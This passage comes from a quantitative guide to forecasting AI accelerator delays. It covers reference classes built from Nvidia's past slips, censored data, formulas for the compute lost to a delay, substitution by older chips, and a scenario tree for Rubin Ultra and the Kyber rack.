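With ten past cases, the chance that the next slip is worse than all of them is 1/11, or about 9%. The worst of ten slips is therefore only about the 91st percentile, and a forecaster who used it as the 95th would be too confident. It takes 19 cases for the worst slip to mark the 95th percentile, and even then the estimate rests on a single product. With Nvidia's five generations, the chance that the next slip is worse than Blackwell's, the worst of the five, is one in six.

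The middle of the distribution is more stable. De Reyck and colleagues suggested testing a reference class by removing cases at random and recalculating. Removing each of Nvidia's five slips in turn gives medians between 0.75 and 2.75 months, compared with 2 months for the full set. Removing Blackwell cuts the largest slip from 6 months to 3.5.

Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 cases enough for proper reference-class forecasting and fewer than 20 too few, although De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence that 20 to 30 suffice. Smaller classes can still help when a forecast needs less certainty. Ten cases can reasonably support a date with a 60% chance of being met, but not one with a 95% chance. In one study that Oxford Global Projects reviewed, a researcher used ten offshore wind farms to recommend extending a schedule by 30% for a 60% chance of finishing on time.

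Exchangeability is also an idealisation. Nvidia's generations share engineers and suppliers, and each team learns from the previous chip, so five generations may provide less evidence than five independent cases.

### Borrowing cases from other companies

A forecaster can get more cases by including other chipmakers, such as AMD and Intel, at partial weight. This is a compromise between treating their products as just as informative about Nvidia as Nvidia's own and treating them as irrelevant. If each outside case counts as half a case, the forecaster sorts all the delays together and adds up their weights instead of counting products.

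The number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative is

effective cases = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Five Nvidia cases at full weight and five outside cases at half weight give nine effective cases (7.5² ÷ 6.25). The half weight is a judgement, so the forecaster should try other values.

Oxford Global Projects faced a similar choice about whether to pool British and foreign projects. They recommended a UK-only class for road costs, where they had about 200 British cases, but a pooled class for road schedules, where they had seven. They also pooled classes when statistical tests found no significant difference between them. De Reyck and colleagues pointed out that such tests can miss large differences when samples are small. With five Nvidia products, a test could hardly tell whether the company's record reflects its punctuality or luck.

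### Products that have not arrived

Some products have no final slip yet because the company has not released them. Statisticians call such cases censored and analyze them with survival analysis, a set of methods named for medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three products arrived 2, 5 and 9 months late, and a fourth is already 6 months late and still unreleased. Leaving out the fourth product gives a one-in-three chance of being more than 6 months late. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool for censored data such as this, counts the fourth product as unreleased through month 6. At each arrival, the forecaster multiplies the share of products still unreleased by the fraction of waiting products that did not arrive then. At 2 months, three of the four products are still unreleased, so the share is 3/4. At 5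 months, two of those three are still unreleased, so the share falls to 3/4 × 2/3, or 1/2. No other product arrives by 6 months, so the chance of being more than 6 months late is one in two.

The calculation assumes that the unreleased product will eventually arrive, following the same pattern of delays as the others. That is reasonable for a late product but wrong for a cancelled one, such as Intel's Falcon Shores. The forecast therefore needs a separate probability that the product never arrives.

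Flyvbjerg retells a story from Kahneman that shows how much abandoned projects can matter. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked about similar teams, the team's own expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Half of all the teams is about five-sixths of those that finished, so the median time to finish, counting the teams that gave up, was probably close to ten years. Leaving those teams out would have made the median too early. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

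### A distribution for Feynman's date

The worked example counts each of the five dated Nvidia generations once and treats slips as additive. Feynman's promised window is calendar 2028, whose midpoint is 1 July. The target milestone is first shipment, but some of the slips were measured to the start of general availability, so the estimated date may be slightly too late.

That window is wider than most of the old ones, so the table shows dates measured from both its midpoint and its end. The five past slips divide the possible outcomes into six intervals, and under exchangeability the new slip has a one in six chance of falling in each.

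| Chance of shipping by the date shown | Case | Slip from midpoint, months | Feynman date | Slip from end, months | Feynman date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | GB300 | −1 | 1 June 2028 | −6 | End of June 2028 |
| 33% | Rubin | −0.5 | Mid-June 2028 | −3.5 | Mid-September 2028 |
| 50% | H100 | +2 | 1 September 2028 | +0.5 | Mid-January 2029 |
| 67% | H200 | +3.5 | Mid-October 2028 | +2 | End of February 2029 |
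| 83% | Blackwell | +6 | 1 January 2029 | +4 | End of April 2029 |

Nothing in the record favours one way of measuring over the other, so the example weights them equally. For any date, the forecaster interpolates linearly between neighbouring rows to find both probabilities, then averages them. The probability by 31 December 2028 is 83% measured from the midpoint and 48% measured from the end, which averages to 66%. The average reaches 50% in early October 2028.

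The 80th percentile depends partly on assumptions about delays longer than Blackwell's, for which there is no data. Even the most extreme assumptions only move it between mid-February and early April 2029, so mid-March is a reasonable value.

Next comes the adjustment for Feynman itself. According to Jon Peddie Research, it will be Nvidia's first product with GPU dies stacked on top of each other. It will also use custom high-bandwidth memory and a new TSMC manufacturing process called A16. That much novelty resembles Blackwell more than Rubin or the GB300. Suppose a forecaster guesses a slip of 7 months, one month worse than Blackwell's, and thinks they could pick the later of two chips 65% of the time. Both numbers are illustrative. Then ρ is about 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 0.3. The average of the five slips is 2 months, so the corrected slip is

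2 + 0.3 × (7 − 2) = 3.5 months

This is 1.5 months more than the class average, so every date in the distribution shifts 1.5 months later. The range should also narrow by about 5%, which is too little to matter here.

| Date | Chance that Feynman has shipped |
| --- | --- |
| Start of August 2028 | About 20% |
| Late November 2028 | 50% |
| 31 December 2028 | 58% |
| Start of May 2029 | About 80% |

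Nvidia could therefore keep its promise of a 2028 release and still ship Feynman for only the last few weeks of the year. The missing 95th percentile matters little in this example, because a chip that first ships in June 2029 and one that first ships in 2031 both add nothing to the 2028 total. It would matter much more in a forecast for 2029 or 2030.

### How the date moves with the class

The table below repeats the calculation for other reference classes, before any adjustment for Feynman's design. The "chipmakers" row adds AMD's three products, Ponte Vecchio and Falcon Shores at half weight, and treats Falcon Shores as never arriving. The dates for these added products are still provisional. The row leaves out Microsoft's Maia 200, which is known mainly through reports of its delay. The IT rows apply Oxford Global Projects' percentages to Feynman's 19-month lead and count from 1 July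 2028.

| Reference class | Cases | Median date | 80th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia generations | 5 | Early October 2028 | Mid-March 2029 |
| Chipmakers, others at half weight | 10 | Late October 2028 | Around the end of 2029 |
| Chips with a similar lead | 2 or 3 | July 2028 to September 2029 | Too few cases |
| IT projects, international | 1,318 | 1 July 2028 | Start of June 2029 |
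| IT projects, UK only | 36 | Late April 2029 | September 2030 |

Adding the other chipmakers moves the median by about three weeks but the 80th percentile by about nine months. Most of that change comes from Intel's two failures. No case was between 7 and 24 months late, so the new 80th percentile is mostly interpolation. The chance of shipment in 2028 falls only slightly, from 66% to 63%.

Chips announced with a similar lead should in principle be the most relevant class, but that class contains only Rubin, Ponte Vecchio and the X100, which may have become Rubin. The large IT classes have plenty of cases, but a government software project has little in common with a GPU. They are still a useful warning that an 80th percentile about a year after the promised date is ordinary for complex technical projects.

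### Objections

Critics of reference classes point out that every product belongs to many of them, and no rule identifies the right one. Feynman is an Nvidia chip, a chip promised 19 months ahead and a chip with stacked dies, and each class gives a different date. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this problem and described the choice as a trade-off between a broad class with many cases but poor matches and a narrow class with good matches but few cases. A practical approach is to calculate forecasts from several classes and treat the disagreement between them as part of the uncertainty. Conclusions that hold across classes, such as the roughly two-in-three chance, before the design adjustment, of a 2028 shipment, deserve more trust.

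Engineers may object that an average of past delays ignores the specific cause of each one. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, July 2026) relays SemiAnalysis's explanation that the reported delay came from problems with the midplane, a circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia denies the delay. A forecaster who knew that the midplane was faulty, or that engineers had fixed it, would know more about Kyber than they could learn from any table of past delays.

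But such knowledge usually comes late. When Nvidia gave its Blackwell schedule in May 2024, the fault that delayed the chip was not public. A forecaster could still expect that something might go wrong without predicting that fault. The reference class is the better starting point, and the forecast should change when specific evidence arrives.

Forecasters may also use specific details mainly as excuses for optimism. To help prevent this, Britain's HM Treasury requires clear, independently verified evidence that planners have dealt with a cause of delay before they reduce an uplift. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise recommends that any downward adjustment pass a "critical test of objectivity". For a chip, working samples in customers' hands would be stronger evidence than an executive's statement that the roadmap is intact.

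The last objection is that a known correction changes incentives. If everyone knows that forecasters add three months to Nvidia's dates, Nvidia could announce dates three months later and always look punctual, and forecasters who kept adding three months would be too pessimistic. Flyvbjerg acknowledged a similar problem in construction, where contractors may spend a reserve simply because it exists. British actuaries also complained that large allowances distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017).

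A chipmaker has less room to pad its dates than a builder has to spend a reserve, because customers planning data centres might choose a competitor with an earlier date. If Nvidia started padding, its recorded delays would shrink, and after a few products so would a discount based on recent cases. Widening the announced release window is harder to detect than padding. Feynman's window is four times as wide as the H100's, which makes it much easier to meet. Recording the width of each window would at least show that change.

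## Working out how much compute a delay removes

The median date for Feynman's first shipment is late November 2028, almost five months after the midpoint of its promised window. A five-month delay need not remove five months of Nvidia's output, because the factories will be making other chips in the meantime. The loss depends on how much of Nvidia's supply is delayed and on what ships instead. Two limiting cases are easy to calculate. In one, every shipment moves back by the same amount. In the other, Nvidia ships as many chips as planned, but more of them are of the older generation.

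### When all supply moves back

Suppose that the compute shipped per day grows by a factor of *g* each year, and something delays all of it by *d* years. On any given date, factories then ship what they would otherwise have shipped *d* years earlier. The share of compute lost is

share lost = 1 − *g*^(−*d*)

The formula also works for a calendar-year total, because every day of the year loses the same share.

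At Epoch AI's October 2026 growth estimate of about 2.5× a year, a one-quarter delay removes 1 − 2.5^(−0.25), or about 20%, of compute. The table shows the loss for other delays and growth rates.

| Yearly growth in shipments | 1 month late | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× (illustrative slowdown) | 3% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2.5× (Epoch AI, since 2024) | 7% | 20% | 37% | 60% |
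| 3.3× (Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the total stock since 2022) | 9% | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 6× (Epoch AI, for 2023) | 14% | 36% | 59% | 83% |

The same three-month delay removes almost four times as much compute at 2023's growth rate as it would in a slowdown. A forecaster therefore needs a growth rate for the period of the delay, and the recent average may be wrong for 2028. The Japanese bank Nomura expects global AI server shipments to grow by only about 3% that year, according to *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026). Compute would grow faster than that because newer servers are more powerful, but probably by less than 2.5×. Epoch AI's rate also covers all the large chipmakers, so Nvidia's own rate could differ.

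A forecaster who extends Epoch AI's 2.5× trend to 2028 and then subtracts a typical slip counts delays twice. The period Epoch AI used includes Blackwell's late ramp in 2024, so the trend already reflects at least one serious delay. The formula is meant for forecasts that assume every product on the roadmap arrives on time.

The trend's latest data points may be low for a similar reason. Epoch AI found signs that growth had slowed further, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations, before Rubin sales began.

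### When older chips fill the gap

A fault in one new chip rarely stops the factories from making the previous one. Suppose the total number of chips stays fixed. Let *s* be the new chip's share of units and *r* its performance relative to the old chip. The average performance per chip, measured in old chips, is

(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × *r* = 1 + *s*(*r* − 1)

For example, the market research firm TrendForce cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPUs in 2026 from 29% to 22% in *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026). With *r* set at an illustrative 3.5, average performance falls from 1.725 to 1.55. Compute therefore falls by about 10%, although the number of Rubins falls by 24%. By the first formula, Nvidia would lose the same 10% of compute if all its shipments were about six weeks late.

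The loss depends heavily on *r*. If Rubin were only twice as powerful as the older chip, the loss would be about 5%. As *r* increases, the loss approaches the full 24%, because the older chips contribute relatively less.

In practice, older chips may replace only some of the missing new ones. If *f* is the number of older chips that ship for each missing new chip, the formula becomes

share lost = *m*(*r* − *f*) ÷ (1 + *s*(*r* − 1))

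where *s* is now the planned share and *m* is the number of missing new chips divided by the planned total of all chips. In the TrendForce example, *m* is 0.07. The loss is 10% if older chips replace every missing Rubin (*f* = 1) and 14% if they replace none (*f* = 0). Even full replacement recovers less than a third of the missing compute, since each older chip does only 1/3.5 of a Rubin's work.

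These formulas assume only two generations, but Nvidia was selling three in 2026. In TrendForce's revision, Blackwell's share rose from 61% to 71%, while the older Hopper's share fell from 10% to 7% because of uncertainty over US and Chinese policy. Part of Blackwell's ten-point gain therefore came from Hopper's decline, which was unrelated to Rubin's problems.

Counting a Hopper as 0.4 of a Blackwell, roughly the ratio of their 8-bit ratings, changes the total loss from 10.1% to 9.4%. Rubin's shortfall alone would reduce compute by 10.5%, but the switch from Hopper to Blackwell offsets about one percentage point of that. The two-generation version is accurate enough here, but it would be less accurate if the oldest chips were a large share of sales.

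### What happened to forecasts of Rubin

TrendForce published its revision in April 2026, several months before Rubin shipped. It blamed the time needed to validate HBM4 memory, a change of networking hardware, much higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling. But it barely changed its forecast for Nvidia's total high-end GPU shipments, lowering expected growth from 26.8% to around 26%. Together with the change in shares, this implies that TrendForce expected other Nvidia chips to replace about nine in ten of the Rubins cut from its forecast.

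Suppliers were more confident. *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that makers of Nvidia's servers expected to finish the transition in the second quarter and see growth from the third.

Nomura made its own cuts in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). The NVL72 rack comes in Blackwell and Rubin versions, so the rack figures include both.

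| Nomura's forecast | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin-family chips, 2026 | 2.02 million | 1.63 million | −19% |
| NVL72 racks, 2026 | 62,000 | 60,000 | −3% |
| NVL72 racks, 2027 | 66,000 | 75,000 | +14% |
| NVL72 racks, both years | 128,000 | 135,000 | +5% |

Nomura said that poor HBM4 yields, limited packaging capacity at TSMC and the cooling needs of denser racks had pushed some deliveries from late 2026 into early 2027. 杨 reads the change as a deferral of orders rather than a fall in demand. The late racks account for only part of the higher 2027 figure, which Nomura also linked to SpaceX's plan to expand its computing capacity from about 3 gigawatts to more than 13 during that year.

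By a rough calculation, the delay cuts the compute in Nvidia's 2026 NVL72 racks by about 12%, although the number of racks falls by only 3%. The calculation again uses 3.5 for *r*, and it treats each chip in Nomura's forecast as one package and assumes that every Rubin ships in a 72-package rack in the year it is made. Rubin racks then fall from about 28,000 to 22,600, while Blackwell racks rise from about 34,000 to 37,400, which replaces a little over 60% of the missing Rubin racks.

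The second assumption is doubtful, because 杨 describes Nomura's chip figures as supply, and chips made in December may not ship in a rack until the new year. The 12% is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the loss.

In its November results, Nvidia described Rubin's production ramp in the same months as "the fastest product ramp in the company's history", according to TechPowerUp. Both accounts can be right, because Nvidia was comparing Rubin with its earlier products, while Nomura was comparing it with its own earlier forecast. Nvidia did not provide a shipment count or an average price, as Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, so its results can't confirm or refute the figure of 1.63 million.

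Rubin also met its roadmap date, but analysts cut their forecasts of its 2026 volume by around a fifth to a quarter, because they had assumed a steeper ramp than they later thought possible. A forecaster who discounts only the date of first shipment would miss this kind of loss.

TrendForce's and Nomura's figures are forecasts, so they show only that analysts expect substitution. The Blackwell delay of 2024, which moved the ramp from August–October to the following quarter, provides some evidence from actual sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's shipments of H100s and H200s, the main Hopper chips, rose 22%, from about 649,000 in the second calendar quarter to 791,000 in the third. That was faster than the previous quarter's 18% rise and close to the 26% per quarter that corresponds to growth of 2.5× a year.

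So Hopper sales kept growing when Blackwell failed to arrive, as expected in the substitution case. But Nvidia may have planned part of that increase anyway, and Epoch AI spreads each of Nvidia's financial quarters evenly over the calendar, so the timing is imprecise. Hopper shipments then fell by 14% in the fourth quarter, when about 200,000 B200s shipped.

### When older chips can't fill the gap

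Older chips can substitute for a delayed chip only if the cause of the delay doesn't affect them too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and memory, rather than processor dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. A general shortage of either would limit production of both old and new chips, so *f* could be close to zero.

Nomura's explanation for Rubin includes both kinds of problem. Low HBM4 yields affect Rubin but not Blackwell, which uses the older HBM3E. If Rubins are waiting for memory, TSMC can use the idle packaging capacity for Blackwells, provided that memory makers can supply enough HBM3E. But if packaging is the limit, an extra Blackwell would take capacity that a Rubin needs.

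Older chips also take months to make, so Nvidia has to order them before it knows how long a delay will last. If engineers discover a fault in October, there is little time to replace the missing chips with older ones by December. A delay discovered late can therefore remove more of a year's compute than an equally long delay that the company foresaw in spring.

A site's design can also make it harder to install older chips in place of delayed ones. The current Rubin rack is based on the Blackwell rack, so a site built for Rubin can probably take Blackwell racks. A site designed for Kyber, the new rack planned for Rubin Ultra, might need different power and cooling equipment before it could use older racks.

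This matters less for Nvidia's total than for the site's owner, as long as other customers are waiting. Nvidia's management said in November that it allocates supply first to customers whose sites and funding are ready, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call. So if one customer can't install its racks, another can take them. Nvidia's total falls only when many customers are unprepared at once, which is more likely if they have all designed their buildings around the same late rack.

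Finally, buyers may prefer to wait for the new chip. If it will do 3.5 times as much work for less than 3.5 times the price, a customer who buys the old one gets less work per dollar for years. There was little sign of waiting in 2026. On the same call, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hoppers at up to twice the original price, and that rental prices for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch.

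Those figures come from a company that sells the chips, and they concern chips already installed. They are good evidence that customers would accept more Blackwells if Nvidia could make them, but not that Nvidia could make more. If demand weakens by 2028, customers will have less reason to accept an older chip, and *f* could fall even if the factories have spare capacity.

### Year-end totals and later stocks

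A rack that slips from December 2028 to January 2029 drops out of the running example's total but still counts in full in a forecast of the stock at the end of 2030. The amount of compute a delay removes can therefore depend more on the date of the forecast than on the length of the delay.

Suppose that shipments grow steadily at 2.5× a year and nobody retires any chips. The table shows how much of each of three totals comes from the last quarter of 2028, and how each total changes if a delay permanently removes 30% of that quarter's shipments.

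| Total | Share from the last quarter of 2028 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute shipped in 2028 | 34% | 10% |
| Stock at the end of 2028 | 20% | 6% |
| Stock at the end of 2030 | 3% | 1% |

The loss shrinks by 2030 because later shipments are much larger. At this growth rate, the last two years of shipments always make up 84% of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise states that they would be a large majority even if chips lasted forever. In older work on Nvidia alone, Epoch AI found that a chip generation and its predecessors together tend to fall below half of all accumulated compute about four years after that generation is introduced.

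If the missing chips ship in early 2029 rather than never, the delay doesn't reduce the total shipped by 2030. Nomura expects roughly this for the late Rubin racks. Their buyers still lose computing time. A million H100e arriving three months late provides three million fewer H100e-months of compute, which matters to anyone who planned to train a model in those months.

All of this assumes that the products after the late one ship on schedule. If one delay pushes back every later generation by a quarter, the first formula applies to all shipments from then on. By the end of 2030 the stock would be almost 20% smaller, instead of 1% or less.

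Nvidia's record doesn't settle which of these is more likely. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin roughly met the dates Nvidia promised in early 2025, but Nvidia already knew about Blackwell's delay when it made those promises. If Rubin was the chip listed as X100 on the 2023 roadmap, some of Blackwell's delay may have carried over to it.

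## Drawing a scenario tree for a product ramp

How much compute a delay removes depends on what ships in place of the late product. For Rubin Ultra, what ships instead depends on a few specific events, such as whether Nvidia's suppliers can make one difficult circuit board. This kind of problem suits a scenario tree, which is a set of branching outcomes with a probability on each branch and a value at each end.

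### When a tree works better than a smooth curve

A smooth distribution works well when many small causes push the outcome up or down, but badly when one event splits the outcomes into separate groups. Suppose a new memory chip either passes its qualification tests in March or fails and has to wait six months for another attempt. The accelerator that needs it will start shipping soon after March or soon after September. A bell curve fitted to those outcomes could peak around June, when shipments are very unlikely to start.

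Such events are common in this industry. Nvidia had to change Blackwell's mask in 2024, TrendForce blamed part of its cut to Rubin's 2026 share on the time needed to validate HBM4, and Intel withdrew Falcon Shores. A question belongs in the tree only if it has a clear answer and the answer changes the result a lot. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 endpoints, far more than anyone can assign sensible probabilities to.

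### The shape of a ramp

Output of a new chip usually rises slowly while engineers fix early faults, then quickly, and then levels off at a limit set by suppliers or customers. Plotted against time, this makes an S-curve. It has a start date, a duration and a ceiling, which is the monthly output once the ramp is over. One simple version is

monthly output = ceiling × (3*x*² − 2*x*³)

where *x* is the share of the ramp's duration that has passed. Output is half the ceiling at the halfway point. The total shipped since the start, with the duration in months, is

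ceiling × duration × (*x*³ − *x*⁴ ÷ 2)

By the end of the ramp this comes to half of ceiling × duration. The ramp therefore ships as much as a factory that stands idle for the first half of the period and then runs at full output. If a ramp starts and finishes within the same year,

output in the year = ceiling × (months left at the start date − duration ÷ 2)

Starting three months later costs as much as stretching the ramp by six months.

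Nvidia's recent products indicate roughly how long a ramp lasts. With a six-month ramp starting on the first day of a quarter, output averages 19% of the ceiling in that quarter and 81% in the next. Rubin's share of data-centre revenue in its first quarter was also 19%, based on figures from Shilov and NVIDIA, while Blackwell started faster and then rose more slowly. Revenue probably overstates a new chip's share of units, because new chips cost more, but six months is a reasonable guess for a chip that goes into a familiar rack. A chip that needs a new rack may take longer, as the GB200 did.

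### Nvidia's plan for Rubin Ultra

In 2025, Nvidia planned to ship Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 in NVL576, a rack-scale system built on the new Kyber rack, as Zuhair described in *NVIDIA Unveils Development On 'Kyber' Rack-Scale Generation*. The rack would hold 576 dies in 144 packages, each with four dies and a terabyte of HBM4E, an improved version of HBM4.

In March 2026, *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie, Nishball and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) forecast that Nvidia would sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon, the existing rack design that holds 72 packages, as well as in Kyber. The name NVL576 now meant eight Oberon racks joined by optical links, expected in low volumes for testing. So Nvidia already had a way to sell Rubin Ultra without Kyber months before anyone reported a delay.

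Kyber is meant to make 144 GPUs work as a single computer. It holds them in vertical trays that plug into a large circuit board, the midplane, which connects them to the switches at the back. Patel and colleagues describe two midplanes per rack, each serving 18 trays. According to a technical analysis relayed by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, the board has 78 layers, made by pressing three 26-layer boards together, with copper lines no more than 25 micrometres wide. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000 of them and make the rack at least 30% heavier.

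### The reported delay

The first bad news about the chip came around late June 2026, when Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version because of packaging problems. Wccftech explained that such a large package could warp, which would lower yields. It also relayed a claim that Nvidia would lose no compute, because it would mount two-die packages in pairs on the same board.

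On 6 July, SemiAnalysis reported on X that Kyber was delayed to 2028 because the midplane was hard to manufacture. Huang had shown the rack at Nvidia's GTC conference three months earlier.

Nvidia had also considered a stopgap called NVL72x2, which put two Oberon racks back to back. Cloud companies objected to its odd shape and the work of running it, and Nvidia dropped it, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. SemiAnalysis also expected the eight-rack NVL576 to be late or limited to small volumes because the optical links were not ready. It confirmed the loss of the four-die chip and estimated that the two-die version would have about half its performance. This is compatible with the claim that Nvidia would lose no compute, since two of the two-die packages would match one four-die package.

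SemiAnalysis predicted that Nvidia would make up the gap in sales by selling many more Oberon racks, with both Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* adds that SemiAnalysis's forecast for Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue in the second half of fiscal 2027 was 20% above Wall Street's, but that period ends in January 2027, before Rubin Ultra is due. Investors reacted similarly. Nvidia's shares barely moved, although shares in the circuit-board maker Ibiden fell by as much as 10%.

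Nvidia denied the Kyber delay, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan thought the problem unlikely to alter the chip roadmap or disrupt server supply. Huang called reports of manufacturing delays "not true" at an event in Tokyo on 15 July, according to *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026), though that headline refers to Vera Rubin, not Kyber.

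In August, The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory because it feared it could not buy enough HBM. Some versions used HBM4 instead of HBM4E, and some had fewer than the planned 16 stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. The article also noted that Nvidia's earlier statement, "Our roadmap is intact", left unclear whether the rack was late.

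Kress's statement in Nvidia's November results that "our roadmap is on track" is just as ambiguous. It could be true even if Nvidia shipped Rubin Ultra on time in Oberon racks and shipped Kyber racks a year late.

### Building the tree

The tree below forecasts how much compute Nvidia will ship as Rubin Ultras in calendar 2028. All its probabilities and ramp figures are illustrative.

**Does Kyber ship in volume by the start of 2028?** "In volume" here means at least 100 racks by 31 December 2027, a threshold that someone could check later. The probability in this example is 20%. It is low because SemiAnalysis named a specific fault in a new and difficult part, the kind of problem that delays new racks, but Nvidia's denial makes a lower figure hard to justify.

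**If not, does Rubin Ultra ship in the existing rack instead?** "Yes" means volume shipments in Oberon racks by the middle of 2028. The probability in this example is 75%, because Nvidia had planned such a version before the delay and SemiAnalysis still expected it as of July. The main doubt is whether the product is still worth launching. Rubin already has two dies and 288 gigabytes of memory, so a two-die Rubin Ultra with 192 gigabytes would be hard to sell as an upgrade.

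**Does memory limit output?** "Yes" means a memory shortage keeps output below what the other suppliers could support, even after Nvidia has chosen a smaller configuration. The chance of a yes is 50% if Kyber is on time, because Nvidia would want the most Rubin Ultras then. It is 40% if only the existing rack is available, and 25% if the chip is delayed until late 2028, because memory makers would have more time.

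Each combination of rack answers gets its own ramp. A memory limit lowers the ceiling by 40% and leaves the start and duration alone.

| Branch | Start | Duration | Ceiling, packages a month | Packages in 2028 without a memory limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyber by the start of 2028 | 1 October 2027 | 12 months | 300,000 | 2.65 million |
| Existing rack only | 1 January 2028 | 6 months | 200,000 | 1.80 million |
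| Neither until late 2028 | 1 October 2028 | 12 months | 300,000 | 0.05 million |

In the first branch, Nvidia sells Rubin Ultra in both racks, so the ceiling is higher. The existing-rack branch has a shorter ramp because customers already know how to install Oberon racks. Its output is 200,000 × (12 − 6 ÷ 2), or 1.8 million packages. In the last branch, Kyber arrives a year after its original date, and 2028 contains only the first quarter of its ramp. The factories make 49,000 packages in that quarter, about 1% of what they could make in 2029 at full output.

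The next step is to convert packages to H100e. Nvidia's 2025 plan rated the 144-package Kyber system at 5 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, or about 17.6 H100e per four-die package. A two-die package has half that, 8.8 H100e. If the supply of dies limits production, the tree doesn't need separate branches for two-die and four-die packages, because the same dies would make half as many four-die packages, each with twice the performance.

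The probability of each end is the product of the probabilities along its path. For example, the existing rack without a memory limit has a probability of 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60, or 36%.

| Kyber by the start of 2028? | Existing rack instead? | Memory limit? | Probability | Rubin Ultra in 2028, million H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | – | No | 10% | 23.3 |
| Yes | – | Yes | 10% | 14.0 |
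| No | Yes | No | 36% | 15.8 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 24% | 9.5 |
| No | No | No | 15% | 0.4 |
| No | No | Yes | 5% | 0.3 |

The mean is the sum of each value times its probability, which comes to 11.8 million H100e. Adding up the probabilities from the lowest value upwards gives a median of 14.0 million. The 90% range runs from less than 1 million to 23.3 million.

The mean is below the median because one outcome in five is close to zero. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give a 28% chance of a result between 1 and 9 million, where the tree has no outcomes. The real distribution is less sharply divided than the tree, since Kyber could arrive in July instead of October, but a curve with a single peak would still misrepresent it.

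The median of a tree can also jump. If the chance of using the existing rack falls from 75% to 55%, the median drops from 14.0 to 9.5 million, while the mean falls only from 11.8 to 9.7 million. Giving each end a range instead of a single value would smooth out these jumps.

### Common faults

Branches can overlap. "Kyber ships on time" and "Rubin Ultra ships in the existing rack" are not separate scenarios, because Nvidia planned to do both, and adding their probabilities would count the outcome where both happen twice. Branches can also leave gaps. "Kyber ships in 2027" and "Kyber ships in 2028" omit the possibility that it ships after 2028 or never. Asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order avoids both problems, as long as the last "no" covers everything that remains. Here it includes the cancellation of Rubin Ultra, which would mean no shipments in 2028, barely fewer than if shipments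 started that October.

A subtler mistake is to give a later branch its overall probability instead of its probability given the earlier branches. In the example, the overall chance that Nvidia relies on the existing rack is 60%, which is 80% × 75%. A forecaster who uses that 60% for the second question, in place of 75%, multiplies by 80% again and gets 48%. The chance that Rubin Ultra does not arrive until late 2028 then rises from 20% to 32%, and the mean falls to 10.2 million. The probabilities still add up to 100%, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

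The most likely outcome in this tree, the existing rack without a memory limit, has a 36% probability and gives 15.8 million H100e, which is 34% above the mean. Analysts often treat a single "base case" like this as the expected result. A forecaster who took Nvidia's original rack plan as the base case and ignored the memory problem would use 23.3 million, about twice the mean.

Some forecasts give low, middle and high scenarios without probabilities. Suppose the scenarios are 0.4, 15.8 and 23.3 million. The mean is about 15 million if their probabilities are 10%, 80% and 10%, but about 10 million if they are 40%, 50% and 10%. Readers can't tell which probabilities the forecaster believes, and nobody can check the forecast properly afterwards, because almost any result will be near one of the scenarios or between two of them.

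### Which branch matters

Since the probabilities are guesses, the forecaster should change them one at a time and see how far the mean moves. The next table shows the effect of changing each answer's probability by 20 percentage points, with all three conditional probabilities for memory changed together.

| Probability changed | Mean if 20 points lower | Mean in the example | Mean if 20 points higher |
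| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyber ships by the start of 2028 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Existing rack, if Kyber is late | 9.7 | 11.8 | 13.9 |
| Memory limits output | 12.9 | 11.8 | 10.7 |

The existing Oberon rack matters slightly more to the forecast than Kyber, although Kyber got more press coverage. Even if Kyber had no chance of arriving by the start of 2028, the mean would fall by only 1.7 million H100e, because Nvidia would probably sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks instead.

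The order changes for Nvidia's total shipments, the subject of the running example. An ordinary Rubin is worth about 8.4 H100e by the 8-bit rating of its rack, nearly as much as a two-die Rubin Ultra. If the factories make one extra Rubin for each missing Rubin Ultra, they replace about 95% of the missing compute. Both rack questions then hardly affect the total in H100e, although customers who wanted 144 closely linked GPUs would still lose something that H100e does not measure.

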